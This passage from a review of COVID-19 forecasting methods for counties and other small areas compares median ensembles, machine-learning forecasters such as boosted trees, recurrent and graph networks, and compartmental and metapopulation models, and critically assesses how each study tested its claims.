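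The rankings also varied between counties. The department's own Simple Growth model, which assumes that new cases grow exponentially at the latest estimated rate, came fourth overall but first in 12 counties. Columbia's metapopulation model came last overall but did better than average in Inyo and Plumas, two rural counties. Some models may have come first in a county by chance, since there were so many combinations of model and county.

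White and colleagues found that the ensemble's errors, as a share of hospital capacity, were larger and more variable in less populous counties, where it had fewer models to combine. COVID NearTerm, the top-ranked model, did not forecast any county in the rural northern region. When they counted a missing forecast as a zero, the ensemble had the best total score in more counties than any other model during the Delta and Omicron periods. This scoring is reasonable for small counties because they cannot use forecasts from a model that does not cover them.

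The study has two limits. First, the teams published different sets of quantiles, so White and colleagues could score only the medians, and an ensemble with better ranges would have received no credit for them. Second, the researchers excluded seven counties with 25 or fewer hospital beds from the matched comparison because some forecasts there had an error of zero, which makes the ratio of two errors meaningless. The ranking therefore omits the places where forecasting is probably hardest.

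### Differences between communities

In *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) examined whether some kinds of county get worse case forecasts than others. They used forecasts from 36 models for 3,067 counties, from July 2020 to October 2022. They measured error by the average pinball loss, which for these forecasts is half the weighted interval score (WIS). They divided it by the county's population, took the square root and dropped the largest 1% of values. They then used regression to adjust for the state, the share of residents over 65, several health conditions, the forecast horizon, the phase of the pandemic and the type of model.

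Errors were 6.5% higher in rural and small-town counties than in large metropolitan areas, or about 13% higher before taking the square root of the loss. The gap in errors was 13.3% one week ahead but only 2.0% four weeks ahead. It probably narrows because chance and irregular reporting, which affect small places more, cause much of the error one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, the main source of error is probably misjudging the wave, which affects cities and rural areas alike.

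The gap also varied by type of model:

| Type of model | Extra error in rural and small-town counties | Average error compared with compartmental models |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmental | 6.6% | – |
| Statistical | 9.7% | 7.6% higher |
| Deep learning | 4.4% | 3.7% higher |
| Ensemble | 5.3% | 0.7% higher |
| Baseline | 4.9% | 12.1% higher |

Abrar and colleagues emphasise that deep-learning models had the smallest gap between rural and urban counties, but the gap was nearly as small for the baseline, which only repeats the last count. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from data that are harder to predict, and the statistical models added to it.

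The last column is more surprising, because compartmental models had lower average errors in counties than statistical or deep-learning models. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the view that compartmental models were especially bad at local forecasting. The models forecast in different weeks, and the regression adjusts for that only by broad phases of the pandemic. Dropping the largest 1% of errors may also have helped the compartmental models, since a forecast of continued exponential growth can be wrong by a huge amount. The ensemble figure also needs care, because the hub's own ensembles fall into a separate category for their use of mobility data, with errors a further 14% lower.

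Counties with a larger Hispanic share of the population had higher errors, and those with a larger Asian share had lower ones. The paper reports that errors rose 21.6% for each additional percentage point in the Hispanic share, which cannot be right, because a county whose share was 30 points higher would then have errors about 350 times as large. More plausibly, 21.6% is the difference between a county with no Hispanic residents and one where everybody is Hispanic.

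Abrar and colleagues suggest that poorer access to testing, less complete data or more complex patterns of spread could explain the higher errors, but their regression cannot separate these causes. The baseline also had a large gap, as it did for rural counties, and here its gap was the largest of any type. The models are therefore unlikely to have created the gap. Models that used mobility data had smaller gaps for both rural and Hispanic communities. The relationships with race and ethnicity also changed greatly over time. A larger Black share of the population was associated with much higher errors in the first phase of the pandemic but lower errors in most later phases.

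### Why a median ensemble works, and where it fails

The ensemble of death forecasts made the best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model. But it ranked in the better half of the models more than 75% of the time, which no other model did. Each of the others was sometimes the best, but nobody could know in advance when.

At first, the hub averaged the teams' forecasts at each quantile. It switched to the median in late July 2020, and the European hub made the same change a year later. They switched because extreme forecasts distort a median less than an average. If nine teams predict 100 deaths and a tenth predicts 2,000 because of a faulty data file, the average is 290 but the median is still 100. The median stays reasonable even when almost half of the teams make large errors, provided the other forecasts are reasonable.

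However, if most teams' intervals are too narrow, this method will usually produce an ensemble interval that is too narrow as well. For example, if three models give 50% intervals of 80–120, 130–170 and 180–220, the median of the lower ends is 130 and the median of the upper ends is 170. The ensemble's interval is therefore 130–170, which is no wider than any one model's, even though the three intervals do not overlap.

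Giving better models more weight improves an ensemble only if the same models stay good. Ray (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, recommends the equally weighted median as a robust choice, and recommends weighting models when some have a stable record of success. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* notes that weighted ensembles did well for COVID-19 deaths but less well for cases, because the models' skill at forecasting cases varied from week to week. From November 2021, the hub's official death forecast was a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.

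Any ensemble gains less when its members make the same mistakes. If N unbiased models have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

times the error of one model. This formula is for a simple average, but a median is limited in a similar way.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 28 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
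| 0 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured these correlations for some of the hub's case models and found an average of about 0.60. With that correlation, going from five models to 28 reduces the error by only about 5%. When they sorted the models into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91, so adding another model from the same cluster would barely reduce the error.

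Dudley and Eisenberg point out that the hub's ensemble was only about 1% more accurate than the best single model. They blame the similarity of the teams' methods and data, and propose that hubs reward models for what they add to the ensemble as well as for their own accuracy. The 1% figure is for deaths, and nobody could have known which model was best until the results were known. A health department choosing one model in advance would probably have done worse.

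More varied methods would help, but probably less than Dudley and Eisenberg hope. Even very different models can have highly correlated errors, because they are scored against the same outcome. If a county reports a backlog of 500 old cases, or a new variant doubles infections in a week, every forecast made beforehand will be too low. More varied models would still have had to forecast Omicron in December 2021 from data that mostly described Delta.

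## How do machine-learning forecasters work, and how did they do on local COVID-19 data?

A machine-learning forecaster learns a rule from thousands of past examples, each pairing the data for one place on one date with what happened there afterwards. On local COVID-19 data, the best models beat a forecast that repeats last week's count, and some did particularly well when the epidemic was changing fast. Several papers report that their model beat compartmental models or the US hub's ensemble, but most of those comparisons were too short or too loosely designed to support the claim.

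### Boosted trees and quantile loss

Boosted trees are trained on a table with one row for each county and week. Its columns hold inputs such as recent case rates, the latest weekly growth, the share of tests that were positive and the county's population. The training target is a later outcome, such as the ratio of the next week's cases to that week's. To make a forecast, the modeller fills in a new row with today's inputs, and the trees estimate the target.

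To get a range as well as a best estimate, the modeller trains the trees with quantile loss. This is the pinball loss that Abrar and colleagues used to score county forecasts. If f is the forecast of quantile τ and y is the outcome, then

loss = τ × (y − f) if y is above f,

loss = (1 − τ) × (f − y) if y is below f.

For the 90% quantile, τ is 0.9, so a forecast that is ten cases too low has a loss of 9, and one that is ten cases too high has a loss of only 1. Training therefore pushes the forecast, f, upwards until raising it further would no longer reduce the total loss. Raising f by one case adds 1 − τ to the loss for every outcome below f and subtracts τ for every outcome above it. These effects balance when a share τ of the outcomes lie below f, which is the definition of the quantile.

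Suppose there are ten training rows. In five of them the share of positive tests was rising, and cases the next week were 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 times as high. In the other five it was falling, and the ratios were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Boosting estimates the 90% quantile like this:

1. Start with the same forecast for every row. Any value from 1.5 to 2.0 gives the lowest total loss, so take 1.5.
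2. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates rows whose forecast should go up from rows whose forecast should go down. Here the question is whether the share of positive tests was rising.
3. Work out the best correction for each answer, which is +0.5 for the rising rows and −0.5 for the others.
4. Apply a fraction of the correction, such as a tenth. The forecasts become 1.55 and 1.45.
5. Repeat with a new tree, and stop when the forecasts no longer improve on data kept out of the training.

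With enough trees, the two forecasts approach 2.0 and 1.0, the highest ratios in their respective groups. Five rows are too few to estimate a 90% quantile well, and in practice a modeller needs thousands. A team that submitted county case forecasts to the US hub needed seven quantiles at each of four horizons. If it trained a separate set of trees for each, it would have needed 28 sets.

A random forest also consists of trees, but the modeller builds each one independently on a random sample of the rows and averages their forecasts. Galasso, Cao and Hochberg used 20 trees for each forecast horizon in *A random forest model for forecasting regional COVID-19 cases utilizing reproduction number*. Like the boosted trees in the Spanish and Cypriot studies discussed below, their forest gave each forecast as a single number with no range.

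Trees build their forecasts from the outcomes in the training data, which is a weakness in an epidemic. If the target is a number of cases, they can hardly forecast a count above the highest they were trained on. Using a growth ratio as the target reduces the problem, because an ordinary ratio can still lead to a record count.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network goes through a series one day at a time and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, which is a list of numbers. In one common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update is

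new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate state.

The network calculates the candidate state and z, a number between 0 and 1, from that day's data and the old state. If z is close to 0, that day's data hardly change the summary, which might be right for an unusually low Sunday count. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works similarly but has separate controls for how much old information to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on.

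Zhang-James, Hess and colleagues (2021), in *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases, deaths and reproductive R*, used GRUs in a sequence-to-sequence design, which developers of translation software also use. It has two halves:

1. The encoder goes through 90 days of a county's cases, deaths, reproduction number and mobility data. The model also uses 28 fixed characteristics of the county, such as population density and obesity rates.
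2. The encoder's last hidden state becomes the decoder's first.
3. The decoder produces a forecast for each of the next 30 days in turn.
4. During training, the software compares these forecasts with what happened and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error.

Zhang-James and colleagues also tried 60 and 120 days of input, and both gave larger errors than 90. For the hub, they summed the daily forecasts into four weekly totals. Training with squared error produces one best estimate per day, but a modeller can train the same network with quantile loss to return several quantiles.

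Another way to reach longer horizons is to forecast one week at a time. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Du, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an LSTM that predicts next week's cases, adds that prediction to its inputs and then predicts the week after. Since next week's mobility and survey data are also unknown, a second branch of the network forecasts those. Errors can build up from week to week. If the model overestimates the weekly growth factor by 10% every week, its forecast for the fourth week is 46% too high.

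Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, score every earlier day for its relevance to the forecast instead of keeping a day-by-day summary, so an event six weeks ago can affect the result directly. *COUnty aggRegation mixup AuGmEntation (COURAGE) COVID-19 prediction* (Er, Yang and Zhao, 2021) used a transformer to forecast county deaths one and two weeks ahead from cases, deaths, mobility and population.

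### Graph networks

The networks described so far forecast each county from its own data. A graph network also uses data from the places linked to it. As *Enhancing epidemic forecasting with a physics-informed spatial identity neural network* explains, each region is a node, and edges connect related regions. Edges might join neighbouring counties or counties with many commuters between them. The epidemic models in the review *Multimodal graph neural networks in healthcare* typically combine a network that processes each region's history with graph layers that weight its neighbours. A forecast takes four steps:

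1. A recurrent or similar network turns each county's recent history into a short list of numbers.
2. For each county, the graph layer takes a weighted average of the lists of the counties linked to it. The weights can come from travel data, or the network can learn them.
3. The layer combines that average with the county's own list. Repeating steps 2 and 3 brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours.
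4. A final layer turns each county's list into a forecast. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error over every county.

Suppose a rural county has had two cases in each of the last two weeks. Its residents make 70% of their trips outside the county to a city where cases have just doubled, and 30% to a town where cases are flat. The weighted average of the neighbours' growth ratios is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. If past data show that a county's next growth ratio usually falls halfway between its own and its neighbours' average, the forecast growth ratio is 1.35. A model using only the county's own data would forecast no change.

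Metapopulation models and graph networks can both link places by travel, but a metapopulation model's equations fix how infection passes between places, while a graph network learns the relationship. Fritz, Dorigatti and Rügamer (2022) combined a graph network with a statistical disease model to predict weekly COVID-19 cases in Germany. They argue that most statistical and epidemiological models cannot directly use data on links between places, such as people's movements, while machine-learning models can but are harder to interpret.

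The links may add less than this example suggests. Neighbouring counties usually have the same wave at about the same time, so a county's own recent cases already contain much of the information in its neighbours' cases.

### One model for thousands of counties

Fifty weeks of data from one county provide only 46 training examples for a four-week forecast. Pooled training combines data from many counties, and 3,000 of them provide 138,000 examples, which is enough for a flexible model. Most of the US models described here used it.

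Small counties should gain the most from pooling. Suppose a county of 8,000 people reports five cases one week and ten the next. Its own records may contain no similar week, so they cannot show whether this is the start of a wave or chance. The pooled data contain many similar rises in counties of that size. If the following week averaged eight cases, and had between two and 18 cases 95% of the time, a model trained with quantile loss can learn those figures directly. It would then avoid treating a random rise as a trend, which was probably a common fault of the hub's county forecasts. But the inputs must include the population or the raw count, because a rise from 500 to 1,000 is much less likely to be chance.

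Er and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that pooling helps. They trained one version of their network on state totals only and another on county data, then added up the county forecasts to get state figures. In a test that began in December 2020, the average error one week ahead was 119 deaths per state for the version trained on state totals and 75 for the version trained on county data. Repeating the previous week's deaths gave an error of 81, so the network beat this naive forecast only when it was trained on county data.

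Zhang-James and colleagues tested whether a rule learned in some counties works in others. They trained and tuned their network on 2,381 counties and tested it on 399 others. Agreement between forecast and actual cases was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the rule carried over to some extent. This score may overstate how well it did, because the training counties were going through the same waves at the same time, so the network could learn from them when cases would rise in the test counties.

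Pooling data across counties does not always produce better forecasts. One Quiet Night, a model that Galasso and colleagues used for comparison, fits a separate linear regression to each county, and they note that its average absolute error was low.

Whether a pooled model forecasts case rates or raw counts also affects what it learns. Galasso and colleagues forecast cases per 100,000 people. In a county of 1,000 people, five unexpected cases are an error of 500 per 100,000, the same as 5,000 unexpected cases in a county of a million, even though only the five can easily be chance. A model that treats the two errors alike will largely be fitting noise from tiny counties, whereas a model trained on raw counts will mostly fit the big cities. Taking logarithms or weighting counties by population is a reasonable compromise.

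### Why a new variant breaks the rule

Pooling data across counties provides many more examples of local rises and falls, but hardly any more of national changes. Delta replaced the earlier variants across the US within a few months, so 3,000 counties provide closer to one example of a new variant's effects than 3,000.

Suppose a machine-learning model has learned that, at the current levels of vaccination and mobility, cases fall by 10% a week. A variant then arrives that doubles the number of people each case infects. If one generation of infection takes about a week, cases now grow by 80% a week. Starting from 1,000 cases, the model forecasts 810 in two weeks, but the actual number is 3,240. A compartmental model fitted to the same past data would be just as wrong. But its modeller can raise β as soon as another country publishes an estimate of the variant's advantage, whereas the machine-learning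 model usually has no single number to change.

Heredia Cacha, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues (2023) observed this in Spain, in *Forecasting COVID-19 spreading through an ensemble of classical and machine learning models*. They trained four machine-learning methods, including a random forest and boosted trees, on data from January to the start of September 2021, then forecast daily cases up to 14 days ahead from October to December, when Omicron arrived. Their main results are for the whole country, although they also modelled its 17 regions.

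Adding vaccination, mobility and weather to the case data cut the methods' average percentage error from 60% to 51%. However, it raised the root mean squared error, which depends mostly on the weeks with the most cases, from about 9,500 to 10,000 cases a day. The two measures moved in opposite directions because of Omicron. The methods did best with all the inputs before it spread and with cases alone afterwards. Once Omicron spread, the same levels of mobility and vaccination led to many more infections, so the relationships the models had learned from earlier data were misleading.

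Heredia Cacha and colleagues also fitted four S-shaped growth curves to cumulative cases from the latest 30 days. In calm periods the curves forecast too few cases and the machine-learning methods too many, so averaging them cancelled part of the error. The best combination had an average percentage error of 31%, compared with 42% for the best average of machine-learning methods alone and 50% for the best average of curves alone. The root mean squared error improved by only about 3%, because both kinds of model underestimated Omicron's growth. Adding more inputs improved the machine-learning methods but raised the combination's average percentage error from 31% to 34%, because the errors no longer cancelled as well. A forecaster who knows a method usually forecasts too many cases would do better to correct that bias directly than to rely on another method's opposite bias.

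Retraining helps a model recover after a variant takes over, and pooling data across counties speeds this up. Three weeks after the takeover, 3,000 counties provide about 6,000 examples of how cases change from one week to the next. Four-week forecasts take longer to recover because the first complete example is not available until the fifth week.

Du and colleagues tried to address this problem by adding estimates of how many cases each variant was causing, based on genetic sequencing, to their LSTM's inputs. In a case study of the 2021 Delta wave, limited to the states with the best sequencing data, they found that this could improve forecasts, especially when a variant was new. The approach requires fast sequencing and training data that include an earlier change of variant, and few such changes occur in a pandemic.

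### Tests against a naive forecast

An early comparison of simple methods should provide a baseline for more complicated models, although it includes no machine learning. Lynch and Gore, in *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset at County, Health District*, tested seven methods on Virginia's cumulative case counts from 7 March to 22 April 2020. They forecast one, three and seven days ahead for counties, health districts and the state, and a moving average did best. For counties one day ahead, it tied with repeating the latest count, with a median error of 0.67 cases. At seven days, its median error was 1.69, against 2.43 for repeating the latest count.

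The seven-day result is hard to reconcile with the method Lynch and Gore describe. A cumulative count almost never falls, so an average of past counts is at or below the latest one, and repeating the latest count should be at least as accurate nearly every time. Either the moving average was not an average of past counts, or the two medians cover different sets of forecasts. The study is therefore not a reliable guide to which simple method is best.

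Er and colleagues compared COURAGE with simply using the previous week's deaths as the forecast, in four overlapping test periods that began between August and December 2020. For counties, COURAGE's average error was 6–8% lower one week ahead and 5–11% lower two weeks ahead. For states, it was 15–20% lower two weeks ahead. A smaller improvement for counties is to be expected, because chance accounts for more of the error in a county that reports two or three deaths a week, and no model can remove error due to chance.

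The advantage also depended on how fast deaths were changing. COURAGE's error in two-week-ahead state forecasts was 12% lower than the naive forecast's in the fairly quiet weeks from late August to late September 2020. It was 35% lower in November, when deaths were climbing, and again from mid-January to mid-March 2021. Part of the improvement came from mixup, which creates extra training examples by blending real ones and helped most when the trend was changing.

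### Tests against the US hub's models

Galasso and colleagues forecast cases in 3,068 counties one to four weeks ahead, starting from each of the 11 Sundays from 1 November 2020 to 10 January 2021. Their most unusual input came from the reproduction number, Rt, which the website Covid Act Now estimates for each county and state. Rt measures growth, so it tends to peak before cases do. For each county, the researchers shifted the Rt curve forward by up to 50 days until it best matched the curve of cases adjusted for testing. If the best shift was ten days, the last ten days of Rt gave a first forecast of the next ten days of cases. The random forest then combined these first forecasts with about 48 other inputs.

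This tended to work best in denser counties, where it was least needed. The correlation between the shifted Rt curve and cases was below 0.5 in 1,782 counties, which averaged 89 people per square mile, compared with 273 for all the counties. The forest also made little use of local characteristics. Of its 56 inputs, the 46 on demography, health and mobility accounted for only 14% of the total importance, and the test data and Rt-based forecasts accounted for most of the rest.

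The researchers compared the forest with One Quiet Night and two compartmental (SEIR) models from Johns Hopkins University, in 2,349 counties that all four covered. They report that the forest did as well as or better than the compartmental models, particularly in November, when cases were rising fast. The forest's average error stayed below 300 weekly cases per 100,000 people, which is not small given that the US reported about 17 million cases from November to January, or roughly 400 per 100,000 people a week. The paper gives no naive forecast for comparison.

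The test may also have let future data into the training set. The paper describes removing inputs dated on or after each forecast date, but not removing earlier training rows whose outcomes came after it. If those rows stayed in, the forest was trained partly on data from the period it was supposed to predict. The researchers had been submitting versions of the model to the hub since August 2020, and those real-time forecasts could not have had this fault.

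Zhang-James and colleagues compared their network with nine of the hub's models, including the ensemble, and found it comparable to or better than most, especially at short horizons. But they compared them on only two dates, 23 and 30 November 2020. The two sets of forecasts share three of their four target weeks, and both come from the days around Thanksgiving, when reporting was irregular, so the ranking could easily have been different a month later.

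They also report that the correlation between their 30 November forecasts and actual cases fell from 0.98 on the first day to about 0.70 by the end of the 30 days. A high correlation across counties is easy to achieve because large counties such as Los Angeles consistently have more cases than rural ones, so repeating the previous week's counts would also have produced one. The network did much worse on deaths, with a typical forecast 89% too low in the 399 test counties. The hub's ensemble has included the network's case forecasts since 4 January 2021, but the hub accepted most models that met its format, so inclusion is weak evidence of accuracy.

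Er and colleagues compared COURAGE's death forecasts with those of the models on CDC's website from November 2020 to February 2021. COURAGE had the third-lowest average error for states, behind a compartmental model from Dean Karlen's group in first place and the hub's ensemble in second. One week ahead, the errors were 61 deaths per state for COURAGE, 56 for Karlen's model and 57 for the ensemble. Two weeks ahead, they were nearly equal, at 77, 77 and 79 respectively.

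Du and colleagues ran a much longer test, although only for states. They forecast cases from 52 weekly starting points between August 2020 and August 2021, using data that would have been available at the time. Their LSTM's average percentage error was 22% one week ahead, 32% at two weeks, 44% at three and 57% at four. The LSTM consistently beat the hub's ensemble, with the largest gains during surges and at three and four weeks, where the ensemble was weakest. Its accuracy varied most in January and May 2021, when falling cases levelled off.

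### Two years in Cyprus

Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios (2025), in *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources*, compared boosted trees with ARIMAX, an ARIMA model that can use extra inputs. Cyprus is a country, but with a population of nearly one million it is smaller than many US metropolitan areas. The data run from October 2020 to December 2022 and include five waves. The researchers split them into training and test periods in three ways. These are the average percentage errors from the third split, whose test period includes most of the fifth wave:

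| Days forecast | Boosted trees, in the wave | ARIMAX, in the wave | Boosted trees, other times | ARIMAX, other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 20% |
| 14 | 20% | 33% | 36% | 25% |
| 21 | 27% | 44% | 47% | 29% |

Komodromos and colleagues conclude that boosted trees are better during waves at the longer horizons and ARIMAX is better at other times. The results from their first data split, in which they tested the models on half of the largest wave as well as the last wave, support this less clearly. For forecasts up to 21 days ahead, ARIMAX had the lower average daily error during waves, at 34% against 40% for the boosted trees. The boosted trees were better only at predicting total cases over the 21 days, with an error of 26% against 32%.

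Over each of the two full test periods, ARIMAX had the lower average daily percentage error at all three horizons, even though the boosted trees had more inputs, including hospital, policy and weather data. The researchers also chose those inputs by checking which ones reduced the error in the test periods, which makes the trees look more accurate than they would have been in use. A forecaster could try to combine the models' strengths by switching between them when a wave begins, but would have to recognise the wave in time, whereas Komodromos and colleagues identified the waves from the complete record.

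### Which claims hold up

The studies differ greatly in how closely they reproduce a forecaster's actual task:

| Study | Forecast dates | Data as known at the time | Naive forecast included | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and Gore | Daily for about six weeks | Not stated | Yes | Single number |
| Galasso and colleagues | 11 weekly dates | Not stated | No | Single number |
| Zhang-James and colleagues | Two, a week apart | Not stated | Not stated | Single number |
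| Er and colleagues | Many, after four training periods | Not stated | Yes | Single number |
| Heredia Cacha and colleagues | Many, after one training period | Not stated | No | Single number |
| Du and colleagues | 52 weekly dates | Yes | No, but hub ensemble | Range |
| Komodromos and colleagues | Many, after three training periods | Not stated | No | Single number |

Du and colleagues' claim that their model outperformed the hub's ensemble is the best-supported claim of superiority. They tested a full year of forecasts, scored the predicted ranges as well as the best estimates, and used the data available at the time. However, they designed the model after the whole period had ended, while the ensemble's members had to forecast without knowing what was coming. The main test also ended before Omicron and did not cover counties.

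COURAGE's advantage over the naive forecast is convincing for states but less certain for counties. McDonald and colleagues found that using final data instead of the data available at the time can make case forecasts look up to 10% better, and COURAGE's county advantage was about that size. The COURAGE paper's claim to state-of-the-art performance is contradicted by its own comparison, in which a compartmental model came first.

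In Cyprus, boosted trees were no better overall than a standard statistical model, even though the choice of inputs favoured the trees. That makes this the most reliable finding there. It is plausible that the trees do better during waves, but the evidence comes mainly from one wave.

The other claims cannot be judged. Galasso and colleagues covered a single winter and may have trained on later outcomes, and Zhang-James and colleagues had too few dates. Heredia Cacha and colleagues recommend their combination as an alternative to SEIR models but never ran an SEIR model. They left it out because Spain had stopped publishing the number of recovered patients, although modellers can take the recovery rate from medical studies instead. They also chose their four machine-learning methods partly based on results from the test period.

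Forecasts made before the outcome are better evidence than any of these retrospective tests. Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021) tested Google's model, which adds machine learning to compartmental equations, this way in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19 in the USA*. In the US hub, the machine-learning combination LNQ-ens1 had the best record for cases while it took part. It was not typical, since Abrar and colleagues found slightly higher county errors for deep-learning models than for compartmental ones.

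Where a machine-learning model won, the reason is uncertain. McDonald and colleagues also trained their simple autoregression on hundreds of areas at once, and it rivalled many of the hub's leading models. None of the papers here ran such a pooled autoregression on its own data. The gains they report may therefore come more from training on many places together, which a simple statistical model can also do, than from trees or neural networks.

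## Can compartmental models be adapted to small areas or combined with machine learning?

Modellers have adapted compartmental models in several ways. Metapopulation models account for infections arriving from neighbouring areas. Data assimilation corrects a model's parameters every week as new counts come in. Some hybrids use a neural network to estimate a changing transmission rate, and other forecasters are trained on simulated epidemics because there are too few real ones. These methods have improved some forecasts, but almost all the tests cover states, regions or parts of a very large city, so there is little direct evidence for small counties.

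### Linking areas by travel

If nobody in a county is infectious, an SIR model of that county alone forecasts zero cases for ever. A metapopulation model avoids this by letting residents catch the disease wherever they spend time. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, calculate the new infections per day among the residents of area i as

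S(i) × Σⱼ [c(i,j) × β(j) × I(j)/N(j)] + α,

where Σⱼ means adding up over every area j, including i itself. S(i) is the number of susceptible residents of area i, and c(i,j) is the share of its residents who spend the day in area j. I(j)/N(j) is the infectious share of the people present in area j, counting visitors. The constant α adds one infection every ten days from outside the network.

Suppose a county of 20,000 susceptible people has no cases, but 30% of its residents do all their mixing in a nearby city where 1% of people are infectious. If β is 0.4 per day, the city's term in the sum is 20,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 24 infections a day.

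The values of c(i,j) are hard to find because there are so many of them. New York's five boroughs have 20 flows between them, its 42 neighbourhoods have 1,722, and the 3,143 US counties have almost ten million. Yang and colleagues therefore used a gravity formula, in which the flow between two areas increases with their population densities and decreases with distance. This reduces the unknowns to three exponents, which they had to estimate from the influenza data. The starting values for the distance exponent ranged from 2 to 8, so doubling the distance might cut travel to a quarter or to less than a hundredth.

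For the boroughs, using census data on commuting instead hardly changed accuracy. Commuting data still leave out trips to schools, shops and relatives. The model also assumes that infected people travel as much as everyone else, which is doubtful for those ill enough to stay in bed.

### Updating the model every week

Data assimilation addresses the problem that transmission keeps changing. Forecasters run many copies of a model with different parameter values and correct them all whenever a new count arrives. Yang and colleagues used 500 copies and a method called the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter. Each week has four steps:

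1. Run every copy forward to the end of the week.
2. Take a weighted average of the copies' mean prediction and the reported count, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.
3. Move the copies to the new average and narrow their spread.
4. Adjust the quantities that nobody observes, such as β and the number of susceptible people, according to how they varied with the predicted count across the copies.

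Suppose the copies predict 100 clinic visits on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and clinics report 160. If the error in the clinics' count also has a standard deviation of 30, the new estimate is 130, halfway between the two. If copies that predicted 15 more visits than average tended to have a β 0.01 higher, then raising the estimate by 30 visits raises β by 0.02.

In a small area the report is less reliable. If its standard deviation is 60, the estimate rises only to 112 and β rises by only 0.008. This smaller adjustment is sensible, but the filter then takes longer to detect a real change in transmission. If the forecaster underestimates the noise, the filter will adjust too much in response to an outbreak at a single site.

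The filter does not solve the identifiability problem. A longer infectious period would also explain the extra visits, so the filter adjusts both quantities, and many combinations of the two remain possible.

### New York's boroughs and neighbourhoods

Yang and colleagues tested whether linking areas improves forecasts. They used emergency department visits for influenza-like illness from 2008 to 2013, multiplied by the share of laboratory samples that contained influenza virus. The data covered seven outbreaks, two of them waves of the 2009 pandemic. For each outbreak, they forecast every borough and neighbourhood both with the linked model and with a separate model for each area.

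A forecast of onset counted as accurate if it was within a week of the date when influenza passed a given level. Duration had to be within two weeks, and the total within 20%, and both also required an accurate onset. The table shows how many percentage points linking added to the share of accurate forecasts:

| | Boroughs, seasonal influenza | Boroughs, pandemic | Neighbourhoods, seasonal influenza | Neighbourhoods, pandemic |
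|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | +2.4 | +0.9 | +7.4 | −2.5 |
| Duration | −3.6 | +8.3 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Total | −5.4 | +14 | −2.9 | −1.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that linking generally helped in the boroughs. Over all seven outbreaks, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points for onset, 0.9 for duration and 1.8 for the total. But the gains for duration and total came entirely from the two pandemic waves, and linking made predictions of both less accurate in ordinary seasons. The figures also include predictions made up to five weeks after the event. When the researchers counted only predictions made at or before the event, linking reduced accuracy for the total by 4.3 points.

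Linking neighbourhoods mostly made predictions worse. In ordinary seasons, however, it made predictions of onset 14 points more accurate when the outbreak had not yet begun or was just beginning. This makes sense because a neighbourhood has few cases of its own before an outbreak starts, so its neighbours' cases are the best available warning. Once the outbreak is established, local transmission matters more.

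Too many parameters cannot fully explain the harm, because the linked model has fewer unknowns than the separate models combined, roughly 130 compared with 250. The linked model estimates one infectious period and one duration of immunity for the whole city, whereas the separate models estimate both 42 times.

Yang and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The first is that neighbourhoods differ in age structure and in how readily people go to hospital, and commuting does not spread those differences. The second is that the filter uses each neighbourhood's noisy data to adjust all the others. When they smoothed the data over three or five weeks, the linked model came closer to the separate ones, which supports the second explanation. A forecaster could not smooth the data this way, because the averages include later weeks.

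These neighbourhoods have about 200,000 residents each, and at least four-fifths of US counties have fewer. Noise would probably be a greater problem in a linked model of small counties. But outbreak start times may vary more between counties than between neighbourhoods, which would make the links more useful.

### Regional hospital forecasts in France

COVIDici, a compartmental model of COVID-19 in France, addresses a different flaw. In the SIR equations, someone infected yesterday is as likely to recover today as someone infected ten days ago. COVIDici instead tracks the days since infection and since hospital admission, which makes its delays more realistic. It also gives each area its own transmission rate, which can change over time. The modellers estimated R0 and the delay before hospital admission from national data only, not separately for each area.

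In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) scored the model's original weekly forecasts from January to December 2021. They compared its forecasts of the number of critical-care patients with those from three statistical methods, for 13 regions and for metropolitan France as a whole. One method repeated the latest value, one used autoregression, and one combined ARIMA with exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight.

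Two weeks ahead, COVIDici had a clearly lower median error than the repeated value in only four of the 14 areas, and did clearly worse than the statistical combination in five. Four weeks ahead, no statistical forecast clearly beat COVIDici in any area. It clearly beat at least one of them in seven areas, but beat the strongest, the combination, only in Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes.

A model that does well in quiet periods can have a low median error, but COVIDici made large errors near peaks. Massey and colleagues partly attribute these to new restrictions that the model did not account for. They also tested whether each method predicted that critical care would exceed a chosen level. When it did, COVIDici's four-week forecasts were right more often than the repeated value or the autoregression for most levels, and about as often as the combination.

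By weighted interval score (WIS), at least one statistical forecast clearly beat COVIDici in ten of the 14 areas. COVIDici's ranges were much too narrow because they covered only uncertainty about the average count. If a model puts the average between 95 and 105, for example, chance alone could still produce a count anywhere from about 80 to 120. Forecasters could correct this fault without changing the transmission equations.

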